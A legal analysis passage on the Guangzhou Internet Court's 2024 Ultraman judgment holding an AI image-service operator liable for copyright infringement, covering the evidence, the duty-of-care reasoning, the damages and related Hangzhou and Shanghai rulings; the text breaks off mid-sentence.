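# The Guangzhou Internet Court's 2024 Ultraman ruling on copyright liability for AI-generated images

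## The dispute and the law that applied to it

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court, in southern China, held the operator of an AI image service liable for copyright infringement because the service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman when users asked for them. The court ordered the company to prevent further pictures of that kind and to pay 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 US dollars. The case, (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu No. 113, raised the unsettled question in Chinese copyright law of who infringes when a machine makes an infringing picture at a user's request.

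### The parties and the website

Ultraman began as the hero of a 1966 Japanese science-fiction television series and has since become a family of related characters, including Ultraman Tiga and Ultraman Dyna. The franchise has something like a cult following in China, where it has won awards and dominated toy sales, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, a commentary based on the English translation of the judgment. The Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright. *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the company had also registered pictures from the series with the Chinese Copyright Office.

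The plaintiff was Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA), which some sources call Shanghai Xinchuanghua, after its Chinese name. Linklaters' *China*, a short note on the ruling, describes it as a licensing agency for characters from Japanese animation. SCLA held an exclusive licence from Tsuburaya to the Ultraman works in China. The licence covered copying, adapting and online distribution, and allowed SCLA to sue over those rights.

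The defendant appears in the published judgment only as "AI Company", and its website under the pseudonym "Tab". Tab offered an AI chat function and an AI image generator. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that Tab used another firm's image model through an application programming interface, which let Tab's software send a user's typed request to the model and receive the resulting picture to show the user. The judgment does not name the developer that trained the model, and SCLA did not sue it.

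Accounts differ on who could use the image generator. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024) reports that Tab reserved it for members who paid an extra fee. *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), a detailed Japanese account of the judgment, says the defendant told the court that visitors got some free tries and paying members had unlimited use. The court seems to have preferred the first version, since Wolters Kluwer lists the restriction to paying members among the court's reasons for thinking the infringement had limited reach.

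### From the test prompts to the judgment

SCLA tested Tab in late December 2023. 呉 describes three prompts and their results as the court recorded them. "Generate Ultraman" produced a picture that matched the character. A request to join Ultraman with long hair produced a figure with the character's features and long hair, and a request for Ultraman in an illustration style produced a picture of him in that style. The user could view and download each picture. Bird & Bird quote another prompt, "generate an Ultraman Dyna".

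The plainness of these prompts matters because, as Bird & Bird point out, some AI companies in American lawsuits have accused plaintiffs of in effect hacking their systems, using carefully crafted prompts to force out copies that no ordinary user would get. The firm could not tell from the decision whether anyone had asked the court to examine the prompts. By 呉's account, though, SCLA typed the character's name without describing the silver body, coloured stripes or forehead crystal, so the accusation would have been hard to support.

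The filing date is less certain. Bird & Bird count one month and three days from filing to judgment, which gives 5 January 2024. Wolters Kluwer puts the interval at "just under one month", and The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform* (2024) dates SCLA's filing to December 2023. Bird & Bird's figure is the most precise, and it fits the case number. Chinese courts number a case when they accept it, and number 113 of 2024 suggests that the court accepted this one in the first days of January. SCLA may have submitted its papers somewhat earlier, which would explain the December date.

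After receiving the court papers, the company removed the disputed pictures from its site and blocked prompts containing the word "Ultraman". At trial, SCLA showed that users could still get a picture of the character by typing related words, such as "Tiga" without "Ultraman".

The court gave judgment five weeks later, on 8 February, which was fast even for an internet court. China has three such courts, in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou, which hear disputes that arise online, including online copyright infringement. Bird & Bird estimates that they usually reach a judgment in a few months, compared with six months to two years for ordinary civil litigation, which partly explains the speed.

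### What SCLA asked for and how the company answered

SCLA's requests, which HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* sets out in full, came under three heads:

- an order that the company immediately stop generating infringing Ultraman pictures, take reasonable measures to keep Tab from producing identical or similar ones, and remove the Ultraman material from its training data;
- 300,000 yuan for its losses and reasonable expenses;
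- payment of all the court fees.

The demand about training data reflects SCLA's original claim, which alleged that the company had used its works without permission to train a model, generated substantially similar pictures with it, and profited by selling memberships. SCLA later amended the claim to infringement of three specific rights under copyright law, Wolters Kluwer reports. The court also changed its label for the case from a dispute over internet infringement to one over copyright infringement, according to Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024). The amendment shifted the focus of the case from the model's training data to its output, which SCLA could prove with screenshots.

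The company contested all of SCLA's claims. It argued that it had already stopped the conduct when it received the complaint, and that it had not trained any model because the image function ran on another company's. It denied receiving any of the membership payments that SCLA complained of, and said SCLA had no direct evidence of either profit from the pictures or a loss of 300,000 yuan. The argument about the outside model had the broadest implications, because many companies offer AI services in the same way. If it had succeeded, a rights holder would have had to find and sue a developer whose name might not appear on the public website.

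### The three rights

Article 10 of China's Copyright Law lists the rights that make up copyright, and SCLA relied on three of them. *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*, an article by the Shanghai lawyer 陳, reproduces the definitions.

The reproduction right is the right to make one or more copies of a work by printing, photocopying, recording, photographing, digitising or similar means. The adaptation right is the right to change a work to create a new, original work, such as a film of a novel. SCLA's example was the Ultraman with long hair. The third right, which this report calls the network communication right, covers making a work available to the public, by wire or wirelessly, so that people can access it at a time and place of their choosing. Lawyers normally invoke it against websites that host pirated films or pictures.

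An image generator does not fit the third definition well. A hosting site stores finished files for visitors to access, but Tab had no image of a long-haired Ultraman until a user requested one. The court did not have to resolve this point, because it found the first two rights infringed and declined to examine the third.

### Direct and contributory infringement

Copyright law distinguishes between direct and contributory infringement. A person infringes directly by doing something without permission that the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as making a copy. This is infringement even if the person acts in good faith, although in China an award of damages also depends on fault. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe while knowing, or having reason to know, what that person is doing.

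Two Chinese courts applied different forms of liability in cases about AI-generated images of Ultraman. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for practitioners, the Guangzhou court imposed direct liability, reasoning that the system itself had generated the pictures in response to users' prompts. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found only contributory infringement by a platform where users trained small add-on models to draw Ultraman, because the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective steps against it.

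A LexBlog commentary questions whether a company that merely gives the public access to a model is "actually engaged in direct copying", arguing that the model's developer, rather than Tab's operator, had probably introduced Ultraman to the system during training. It adds that a discussion of how the two companies should share the blame would have been welcome. The objection is a good reason to divide the blame fairly between them, but a weaker reason to excuse Tab's operator, because the pictures SCLA complained of were generated only when someone used the operator's service.

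### The Interim Measures

The second body of law in the case was the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's first rules written specifically for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023. They took effect on 15 August, about four months before SCLA's tests. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and their requirements include security assessments and respect for intellectual property.

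The Measures are departmental rules, so they rank below statutes passed by the national legislature, and they do not themselves entitle copyright owners to damages. The court based the civil remedies on Articles 52 and 53 of the Copyright Law. It used the Measures to decide whether the company counted as a provider of generative AI and to judge how careful such a provider has to be. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons calls the judgment the first court decision to interpret the Measures.

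The court relied on Article 22 to decide whether the company was a provider. That article defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including "by providing programmable interfaces", in HFG's translation. Read literally, the quoted words describe a firm that offers an interface to others, whereas Tab's operator used another firm's interface. The court still applied the definition to the operator and rejected the defence that the outside developer was responsible. The wording made little difference, because a company that offers an image generator to the public fits the general part of the definition.

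### The weight of the judgment and the "world's first" label

The Guangzhou ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. China has a civil law system, in which statutes are the main source of law and earlier decisions lack the force of precedent they have in England or the United States. Courts publish selected "typical cases" to guide lower courts and the public, but China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that these are not binding either. The ruling was also a first-instance decision. The LexBlog commentary suggested that authoritative guidance would come from a higher court or a judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, and The Fashion Law doubted that China's specialised intellectual property courts would necessarily follow the ruling.

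Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the judgment "the first effective ruling of its kind globally" on 27 February 2024, in a story drawn from the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business daily. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak repeated the phrase in *Chinese court issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, and Beijing East IP described the ruling as the "world's first effective judgment" against an AI platform for copyright infringement.

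"Effective" here means legally in force. Under Chinese procedure, a first-instance judgment takes legal effect when the time for appeal, normally fifteen days after the parties receive it, runs out without an appeal. The court ordered the company to stop infringing "from the date this judgment takes legal effect". The Herald's report appeared on 26 February, eighteen days after the judgment, which is consistent with the appeal period having run out. The Global Times headline changed "effective" to "legally binding", which is fair as long as readers understand that the judgment bound only the two parties.

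The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled on generative AI and copyright in November 2023, in *Li v. Liu*, the subject of Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*. The court held that a man who had made a picture with the image model Stable Diffusion owned copyright in it and could enforce that copyright against someone who had reused the picture. In the Guangzhou case, by contrast, the AI-generated picture was the alleged infringement. The Guangzhou court did not decide whether training a model on protected works is lawful.

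Jiang and Wu make a narrower claim in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, that the judgment was the first anywhere on whether a generative AI provider should bear copyright liability when its output infringes an earlier work. This is plausible, since by 呉's count more than a dozen American copyright suits over generative AI were under way by July 2024 and none had reached judgment. But nobody can easily search the first-instance decisions of every country, and the catalogue entry for the English translation of the Guangzhou Internet Court's judgment calls it only "possibly the first case ever" to hold such an operator directly liable. Linklaters and King & Wood Mallesons claimed only that it was the first in China.

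## How the court decided that the images were copies

To prove copying in a Chinese court, a copyright owner usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a chance to see it, and that the two works are substantially similar. The similarity must be in the work's original expression, such as the exact pattern of stripes on Ultraman's chest, and not just in an idea or general style, such as a silver-skinned superhero. The Guangzhou court applied this test to Tab's pictures much as it would have to an illustrator's drawings.

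### Access

The court presumed that the company could have seen the works, because Ultraman is famous in China, anyone can watch or download the series on major video sites such as iQiyi, and there was no evidence to the contrary. 呉 explains that Chinese courts accept such indirect evidence of access, including earlier broadcasts, exhibitions and entries in a public copyright register, and ask whether access was highly probable. SCLA had submitted registration certificates, a list of Chinese awards and the series' streaming record.

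This presumption suits a human illustrator better than it suits Tab's operator. An illustrator who has watched the series can draw from memory, but Tab's pictures depended on whether the outside developer's model had learned from pictures of Ultraman, not on what the operator's staff had watched. 呉 points out that the court made its finding while accepting that the operator had trained no model, and leaves open whether the operator's access or the developer's should count.

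The gap mattered little here, because a system that draws the character accurately when given only his name has almost certainly learned from pictures of him. It could matter more if a user refined a prompt over many rounds and accidentally produced a picture resembling a work they had never seen. Independent creation is not infringement, but 呉 worries that a court that infers access from a work's presence on the internet would find infringement almost every time the pictures looked alike.

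### Comparing the pictures with Ultraman Tiga

The court based its comparison on one version of the character, the "composite type" of Ultraman Tiga. 呉 lists seven visual features of this version, from the silver body with red, blue and yellow lines to the diamond-shaped silver patches on the knees. The court compared ten generated pictures with this version and sorted them as follows.

| Pictures | What they kept from Tiga | What was new | Right infringed |
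|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Silver body with coloured stripes; line from forehead crystal to mouth, with oval eyes on either side; striped V-shaped chest plate | Nothing that the court thought significant | Reproduction |
| 4–6 | Chest plate; chest crystal with a lamp; H-shaped red lines on the torso | Illustration style | Adaptation |
| 7–10 | Typical elements of Ultraman's appearance | Features of other companies' cartoon characters | Adaptation |

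When a user typed only "Ultraman", the first picture that Tab produced was identical to the character, according to King & Wood Mallesons. The court found reproduction without requiring a match in every detail. According to 呉, it relied on three of the seven features, all concerning the head, the chest or the body's general colouring, and did not mention the knees. This is consistent with Chinese courts' practice of comparing works of art by overall colour, shape and structure.

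The prompt "Ultraman in cartoon style" produced images in a new drawing style. Copyright does not protect drawing styles, but the images still had Ultraman Tiga's chest plate and red lines. The court held that these images kept part of the original expression and added new features to it, which made them unauthorised adaptations.

The same reasoning applies to "Ultraman with long hair". The hair was added, but the figure was still recognisably the protected character. SCLA would have had no claim if the user had asked only for a superhero with long hair and received one with a different face and costume, because the two figures would have shared only an idea.

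### The network communication claim

Accounts of the judgment conflict on SCLA's third claim, which concerned the network communication right. Wolters Kluwer reports that the court found that this right was also infringed, relying on its analysis of the other two. King & Wood Mallesons, Beijing East IP and 呉 report that the court did not rule on the claim separately.

The second version is almost certainly correct. According to all three accounts, the court reasoned that the reproduction and adaptation rights already covered the same conduct. Beijing East IP and 呉 add that the court mentioned the novelty of infringement by generative AI. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) likewise lists only reproduction and adaptation in its summary of the ruling. Wolters Kluwer may have mistaken the court's reference to its first two findings for a third finding.

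The court left open whether an image generator makes its pictures available to the public. The law professor 熊 (2025) argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("Copyright Infringement Liability of Generative AI Platforms") that it does not, because it shows each picture only to the user who requested it, and the public can see the picture only if that user posts it.

Any paying member could get a picture of Ultraman from Tab at any hour by typing his name. This works as an answer only if the relevant "work" is the character rather than a particular generated picture, since the same prompt can produce a different picture each time.

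### Whether an adaptation must itself be a work

Jiang and Wu object that the court should first have decided whether the generated pictures were themselves copyrightable. This matters because the statute requires an adaptation to be a new, original work, and Chinese law recognises only people, companies and other organisations as authors. If nobody's creative choices shaped the long-haired Ultraman, it is not a work, and on a literal reading the company did not adapt anything by producing it. The court did find new features in the pictures, but a generator can add such features without anyone making a creative choice about them.

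*Li v. Liu*, the earlier case about a picture made with Stable Diffusion, shows what such choices look like. Li wanted a photographic portrait of a young woman at dusk. The judgment, the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), records how Li went about it:

- Li chose a base model for Stable Diffusion and added a LoRA model, a small add-on trained on a few images that makes a base model produce a particular character or style.
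- Li typed a long prompt covering the subject's face and hair, the light, the camera and the film, and a longer list of things to avoid. Li had copied nearly all of that second list from an online forum.
- After setting the picture's height, the number of processing steps and other values, Li generated a first picture. Li then changed the weight of the add-on, the number that fixes the random starting point and finally the prompt, generating a new picture each time. The fourth was the one in dispute.

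The Beijing Internet Court tested the process at the hearing and found that changing individual prompts or settings changed the picture. It later explained in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), its collection of typical AI cases, that Li had made an intellectual contribution from conceiving the picture to selecting the final version. Li's adjustments reflected personal taste and judgement, which made the picture original.

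SCLA's prompts fell far short of this. Adding "with long hair" to a character's name is a single choice, and the system determined the hair's length, how it fell and the figure's pose. Courts have since become stricter about authorship. According to Chambers, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim in September 2025 because the claimant could not supply complete records of generating the picture. Two months later, a Shanghai district court treated unstructured, list-like prompts as mere ideas. By these standards, the long-haired Ultraman probably had no human author.

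Another Shanghai ruling, on pictures of Medusa, the heroine of the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*, applied the literal reading in full. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the court held that pictures generated directly by AI are not works of art in the legal sense, so the user who had trained a Medusa model had not infringed the adaptation right. The court still found that the user had infringed the reproduction and network communication rights.

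That outcome suggests the best reply to Jiang and Wu, which is that a changed picture may still be a partial copy of the old work even if it is not a new one. The Guangzhou court had already said that Tab's pictures reproduced Ultraman's original expression "partially or completely", in Beijing East IP's translation. SCLA could have won on reproduction alone for the cartoon-style pictures, which kept the whole chest plate. Oddly, the literal reading would also mean that a human artist who drew an imaginative long-haired Ultraman infringed the adaptation right, but a company whose machine generated thousands of unimaginative ones did not.

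Jiang and Wu are right that the court skipped a step. Taking that step would probably have changed the legal label on most of the pictures, but not who won. The pictures that mix Ultraman with other cartoon characters are the most likely exception, because a picture that keeps less of the original is harder to call a copy of any part of it.

### Who makes the copy

Each picture involved a user who typed the request, an operator that passed it on and displayed the result, and a developer whose model did the computing. The court treated the operator, the only one of the three that SCLA had sued, as the direct infringer.

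熊 thinks this was a mistake, because both the intention behind a picture and the result come from the user. In 熊's view, the operator stores no pictures, sends none without a request and cannot determine which elements will appear in the next one, and an operator that uses another company's model takes no part in the generation. 熊 compares the operator to a search engine responding to a query, and would hold it liable only if it knew, or ought to have known, that it was helping a user to infringe. The Hangzhou Internet Court came closer to this view in its own Ultraman case, where, according to Hogan Lovells, it accepted that the platform had not directly created the infringing content.

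Tab's service produced a new picture, while a search engine locates one that already exists, so the comparison between them does not work well for the prompts in this case. The user also contributed none of the protected expression. "Generate Ultraman" is only a verb and a name, and 呉 finds nothing individual or creative in any of the three prompts. The stripes, the oval eyes and the crystal all came from the system. Similarly, when someone asks a painter for a picture of Ultraman, it is the painter who makes the copy.

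This is a good reason to look beyond the user, but it does not explain why the operator should count as the one who made the copies when the developer's model generated the images. 呉 argues from control and profit. Tab's operator used the outside model's computing power, offered the results to the public and earned membership fees in return. Its keyword filter also blocked at least some of the images. 呉 infers that the operator could manage what its service generated, and was so deeply involved that the law should treat it as the copier.

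Japanese courts have reasoned this way for decades. Under the "karaoke doctrine", which goes back to a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a bar called Club Cat's Eye, a business that manages and profits from its customers' singing counts as the performer. In the MYUTA case of 2007, the Tokyo District Court reasoned similarly about a service that let people transfer music from their CDs to their phones through its server. The court held that the operator made the copies, because it ran the server and had designed the software, and ordinary users would have struggled to do this alone.

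The argument has weak points. The company disputed the profit, and its keyword filter did not block everything. More importantly, being able to block a picture is different from making it. A video-hosting site can delete a pirated film, but courts do not usually conclude from this that the site uploaded it. 呉 accepts that the approach stretches the idea of physical copying, and that judges treat the provider as if it had made the copy.

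The operator's control and profit are therefore better reasons for holding it responsible for the pictures than for saying that it made them. The court relied on the Interim Measures' definition of a service provider rather than developing its own theory on this point. 熊 considers that definition unsuitable because regulators wrote the Measures to protect security and the public interest, not to decide who infringes copyright.

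### A prompt that does not name the character

The disputed prompts used the character's name or, in the words of the catalogue entry for the Guangzhou Internet Court's *SCLA v AI Company* (2024), "associated expressions". If a user instead asked for a silver hero with oval eyes, a crystal on his forehead and a striped, V-shaped chest plate, and the system returned Tiga, the court's method would lead to the same result. Access would follow from Ultraman's fame and similarity from a comparison of the pictures, and neither depends on what the user typed.

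呉 argues that a court should instead examine whether the user's prompt copied the details of an existing work, because the picture is the output of the user's words. A similar picture that came from different words would not infringe. 呉 would also excuse the provider if the prompt described a character's features without identifying the work, as long as the provider took proper care and could prove where the picture came from.

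This test is a poor fit for visual art. Copyright in Ultraman protects how he looks, so a picture that looks just like him takes the same thing from its owner whatever prompt produced it. The prompt's wording matters more in deciding who is responsible. A user who describes the stripes one by one supplies some of the design, which strengthens the case for treating that user as a copier too. A user who types only "silver superhero" has no reason to expect a protected character, and only the operator or the developer could have prevented one from appearing, though a filter that blocks names would miss both prompts.

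## What care the provider owed and what it had to do and pay

The operator's main defence was that another company's model had made the pictures. This failed because Article 22(2) of the Interim Measures defines a provider by the service it offers, regardless of who built the model. Regulators have since kept this approach. The national labelling standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, also counts anyone who serves the public "through programmable interfaces" as a provider.

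### An order without fault, damages with it

SCLA asked the court for an order to stop the infringing pictures and for damages, and the court applied different conditions to each. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the court's approach to infringement as strict liability. Because the service had produced infringing pictures, the court found infringement and ordered the operator to stop, regardless of what the operator had known, intended or been able to prevent. The court considered fault only when deciding damages.

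To decide whether the operator was at fault, the court asked whether it had met its duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects of a provider. The court took those precautions from the Interim Measures and found that the operator had neglected three of them.

Article 15 requires providers to set up an easy way to complain, publish the procedure and time limits, deal with complaints promptly and report the outcome. Tab still had no complaint channel on the day of the trial, and HFG report that the court thought this had made it hard for SCLA to complain.

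The operator had also failed to warn users against infringing copyright. Wolters Kluwer notes that Tab had no user agreement or terms of service. The court reasoned that people who use generative AI may not realise that its output can infringe copyright, so the provider has to tell them. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the court cited Article 4(3), on respect for intellectual property, and Article 4(5), on transparency and reliability. Neither paragraph mentions warnings in AGORA's English text of the rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 10, which requires providers to guide users towards lawful use of the technology, would have fit better.

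Finally, Tab did not label its pictures as AI-generated. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires labels that follow an earlier set of rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for generating or altering text, images, sound or video by algorithm. Article 17 of those rules requires a prominent mark where the content might confuse or mislead the public. A user who has just typed a prompt is unlikely to be confused, but someone who later sees the picture elsewhere might be. The court held that the label protects copyright owners as well as the public, because an owner who knows that a picture came from AI can choose a more suitable way to enforce its rights.

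### Labelling since September 2025

The labelling duty has become much more detailed since the judgment. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. The measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, distinguish explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit ones, according to the translation in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The main implicit label is metadata, information stored inside the file.

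Providers must now add both kinds of label when they generate content, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The rules also cover files that users download, copy or export, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. This would have mattered for Tab, whose users could download each picture. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and put a prominent notice on anything they confirm or suspect is AI-generated. Users must declare that they used AI when they publish such content. In March 2026 a Beijing court held a user liable for defamatory AI videos about a dead livestreaming host. The user's failures included not labelling the videos.

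The new rules strengthen the Guangzhou court's argument that labels help copyright owners. Ran and colleagues report that providers must now attach metadata that includes the model or platform that made the content and any identifier the provider gave it. This helps an owner work out whom to pursue, which is hard to do from a visible "AI-generated" mark. An owner who finds an unauthorised Ultraman on social media could therefore trace it to the service that produced it, unless someone had stripped the metadata.

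### What the operator had to stop

The court accepted that the operator's block on the word "Ultraman" had some effect but found it insufficient, because users could still generate the images by entering "Tiga". It ordered the operator to "take corresponding technical measures to prevent users from generating images that infringe", in HFG's translation. It cited as the legal basis Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

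The court also set a standard for how well the measures had to work, but commentators report it differently. King & Wood Mallesons say that no Ultraman-related prompt may produce a picture substantially similar to the protected works. HFG translate the standard as "users can use prompt words related to Ultraman normally" without getting such pictures, and conclude that Tab had to keep accepting those prompts. Bird & Bird, however, give keyword filters, which work by refusing prompts, as an example of what the court required.

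"Normally" most likely describes the prompts that the operator had to guard against. If so, the operator had to prevent ordinary prompts, including those that named individual Ultraman characters, from producing copies, but it did not have to block every contrived one. It could refuse a request or respond with a different-looking hero.

Meeting this standard is harder for an operator that rents its model. 呉 considers retraining the most effective way to avoid infringing output, but Tab's operator had no model to retrain. It could add more names to its filter, though the list would always be incomplete, or it could compare each picture with reference images of Ultraman before showing it to the user. The comparison would also catch images of Tiga generated from prompts that described only his stripes and crystal, but someone would have to decide how similar a picture must be before it is blocked.

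### Why the court did not order deletion from training data

The court refused SCLA's request to have the Ultraman material removed from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. The argument about the outside developer therefore succeeded against this request, though it had failed as a defence to infringement.

Chinese courts might still grant the same request against a developer. Bird & Bird point out that the court left the developer's liability open because SCLA had not sued it. Deleting the pictures from the dataset might not have achieved much, because that does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The developer would also have had to retrain or alter the model to stop it from generating the character.

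### The 10,000 yuan

The award was about 3 per cent of what SCLA had asked for. The evidence established neither SCLA's actual losses nor the operator's unlawful profits, 呉 reports. In that situation Article 54 of the Copyright Law lets a court choose a figure between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan according to the circumstances. The court considered:

- the fame of Ultraman in China;
- the operator's steps after SCLA sued, which had partly worked;
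- the limited reach of the infringement;
- SCLA's costs in gathering evidence and enforcing its rights.

The award included those costs, so the compensation for the copying was even smaller. The operator had ten days to pay once the judgment took legal effect. The court split its 2,900 yuan fee, charging SCLA 1,400 yuan and the operator 1,500 yuan.

*Ultrainfringing* (Ghosh, 2024) quotes the passage near the end of the judgment in which the court explained its restraint. The court called AI a strategic technology and said that, with the industry still young, "it is unwise to overburden service providers with duties". Providers should instead take "reasonable, affordable precautions". The three precautions the court listed fit this description, since a small company could add a complaint form, a warning and a label in a few days. The order to prevent similar pictures could cost far more, especially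 if other copyright owners asked for the same protection. The order was probably also worth more to SCLA than the money it was awarded.

### Whether the precautions would have prevented the copies

None of the three precautions would have done much to prevent the pictures in this case from being generated. People can complain only after a picture exists, and labelling a picture doesn't stop it from copying Ultraman. A warning might deter some users, but SCLA itself ran the tests used as evidence, and it already knew who owned the character.

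Of the duties the court found the operator had neglected, providing a complaint channel is the most likely to have made a difference. The operator acted once it received the court papers, so an earlier complaint might have led to the same measures without a lawsuit. But after those measures, the prompt "Tiga" still produced Ultraman images. An effective filter would have prevented the copies, but the court dealt with filtering in its order, not in its list of neglected duties.

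This leaves a gap in the reasoning on damages. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's fault caused the loss, and it is hard to see how the missing labels on Tab's pictures caused SCLA any loss. Jiang and Wu argue that the court moved the burden of proving causation to the defendant by concentrating on the duty of care, and so avoided problems of evidence that European and American courts have faced. For future cases, 呉 proposes a similar rule that would presume a causal link whenever the provider had neglected its duties. 呉's reason is that the user's prompt and the provider's system both contribute to an infringing picture, and it may be hard to tell which was responsible.

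There is a good case for such a presumption, because the provider knows far more than the copyright owner about how its service works. The court hardly needed it to find that Tab had produced the pictures, since SCLA's screenshots proved that. It would have helped to link the missing label or complaint form to SCLA's loss. If the court did presume that link, Tab's operator should have had a chance to disprove it, for example by arguing that SCLA's own testers would have got the same pictures with every precaution in place. King & Wood Mallesons and HFG both describe the court as going from the neglected duties to fault and then to compensation, with no separate finding on causation. That fits Jiang and Wu's interpretation, but the court may simply have overlooked the issue.

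### Whether breaking a regulation proves fault

The court used the Interim Measures, which regulators enforce with administrative penalties. Under Article 21, these include warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. None of these compensates a copyright owner, which supports 熊's objection to using the Measures in copyright disputes.

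呉 defends the court's approach because it gives providers a clear standard. A judge can compare what a company did with a published list without investigating what its managers were thinking, and the company can read the list in advance to lower its risk. The precautions were also becoming normal practice. Linklaters describe technical guidance from a Chinese standards committee that likewise recommends a complaint channel and a user agreement explaining the intellectual property risks of generated content.

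However, a rule can be clear without being relevant to the person suing. When someone breaks a safety statute, American courts generally treat the breach as negligence only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. By this test, the requirement to provide a complaint channel is a reasonable basis for fault, since copyright owners are among the people likely to complain. The labeling requirement is a weaker basis because it mainly protects viewers from being misled. Article 4(3) is plainly about intellectual property but does not mention the warning that the court derived from it. A breach of the Measures is therefore better treated as evidence of carelessness than as proof of fault towards SCLA, and that evidence is stronger for some articles than for others.

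### How much filtering a court can demand

Ghosh, an American law professor, thinks the order raises hard questions about "how much filtering is required and what triggers a duty to filter". American courts have struggled with similar questions about YouTube and other companies.

Article 14 is fairly clear about when a provider must act, since it applies once the provider discovers illegal content. The operator learned of the Ultraman pictures from SCLA's lawsuit, and the court's order covered only Ultraman. The operator did not have to screen its output for every protected character, which would have been difficult without a list of the characters and pictures for comparison.

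The amount of filtering required is harder to settle. Read strictly, the order requires the provider to ensure that no substantially similar picture appears. But as Ran and colleagues note, a generative model can produce a different picture from the same prompt each time, so a filter that passes a hundred tests may fail on the next request. Substantial similarity is also a legal judgement on which reasonable judges can differ, and software can only approximate it. A filter strict enough to catch every picture of Tiga would also block some pictures of silver-suited heroes that don't infringe copyright.

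The court's remarks on affordable precautions suggest a workable limit on the order. If Tab's filter were competently designed and regularly tested but still let through an occasional copy, a later court should hesitate to punish the operator for breaching the order. The operator would have no such excuse if typing another well-known Ultraman's name still produced an accurate picture, since a list of the characters is easy to find.

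### An operator that takes all three precautions

Suppose another operator rents the same model but has a working complaint page, warns its users not to infringe copyright and labels every picture. A user types "Ultraman Tiga" and receives an accurate likeness. The operator has still infringed under the Guangzhou court's reasoning, because the precautions do not make the picture less similar. SCLA could get an order to stop, but its claim for damages would be much weaker.

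Whether it would fail altogether depends on whether the three precautions are all that reasonable care requires. SCLA could argue that anyone offering an image generator in China should expect requests for Ultraman, and that blocking the best-known names takes little effort. Tab's operator blocked one within weeks. A December 2025 Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot's false statements gives this argument some support. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court cleared the provider because it had used common industry techniques to improve accuracy and had also warned users about errors. By analogy, an image service might need some technical protection against obvious copies in addition to its warning and label.

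呉 thinks that even a careful operator would bear some responsibility unless it could also prove that the source of the infringing picture lay elsewhere. If it could, the user who typed the character's name might be liable instead. Few companies that rent a model could prove this, because they cannot see what the developer trained it on.

Once SCLA used the complaint page, the operator would know about the pictures, and Article 14 would require it to act. If it did nothing, or blocked "Ultraman" but left "Tiga" working for months, SCLA would have a strong claim to damages for that period, even though the operator had taken all three precautions that Tab's operator neglected.

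## How later Chinese courts divided responsibility

On 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, SCLA filed another suit over Ultraman. The law firm CMS names the defendant as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, whose platform let users generate pictures and train their own LoRA models. A similar platform was later sued in Shanghai over Medusa, a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*. The three cases ended as follows.

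| | Guangzhou, Ultraman | Hangzhou, Ultraman | Shanghai, Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who infringed | The operator, directly | The platform, by helping its users | The user who trained the models |
| Platform's precautions | Insufficient | Insufficient | Sufficient |
| Whether training is copying | Not decided | Training can be fair use in principle | Only when the output reproduces the work |

### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

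To make an Ultraman model, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model and adjusted the training settings. The user could then publish the model. According to Chambers, other people combined it with a base model, typed a prompt and got pictures substantially similar to Ultraman. Hogan Lovells reports that the platform promoted these models on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

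The Hangzhou Internet Court gave judgment on 25 September 2024. It held the company liable for contributory infringement. It found no direct infringement of the network communication right, because users had put the models and pictures online. That right fits this platform better than it fitted Tab, since the platform stored finished files.

The company had relied on the "safe harbour" in Article 1195 of the Civil Code. This protects an online service from liability for its users' infringements if it acts promptly once a rights holder notifies it, but not if it already knew or should have known of them. The company argued that its tools were neutral and had many lawful uses, that users had supplied all the Ultraman material, and that it had a notice-and-takedown procedure. The court rejected the defence for several reasons:

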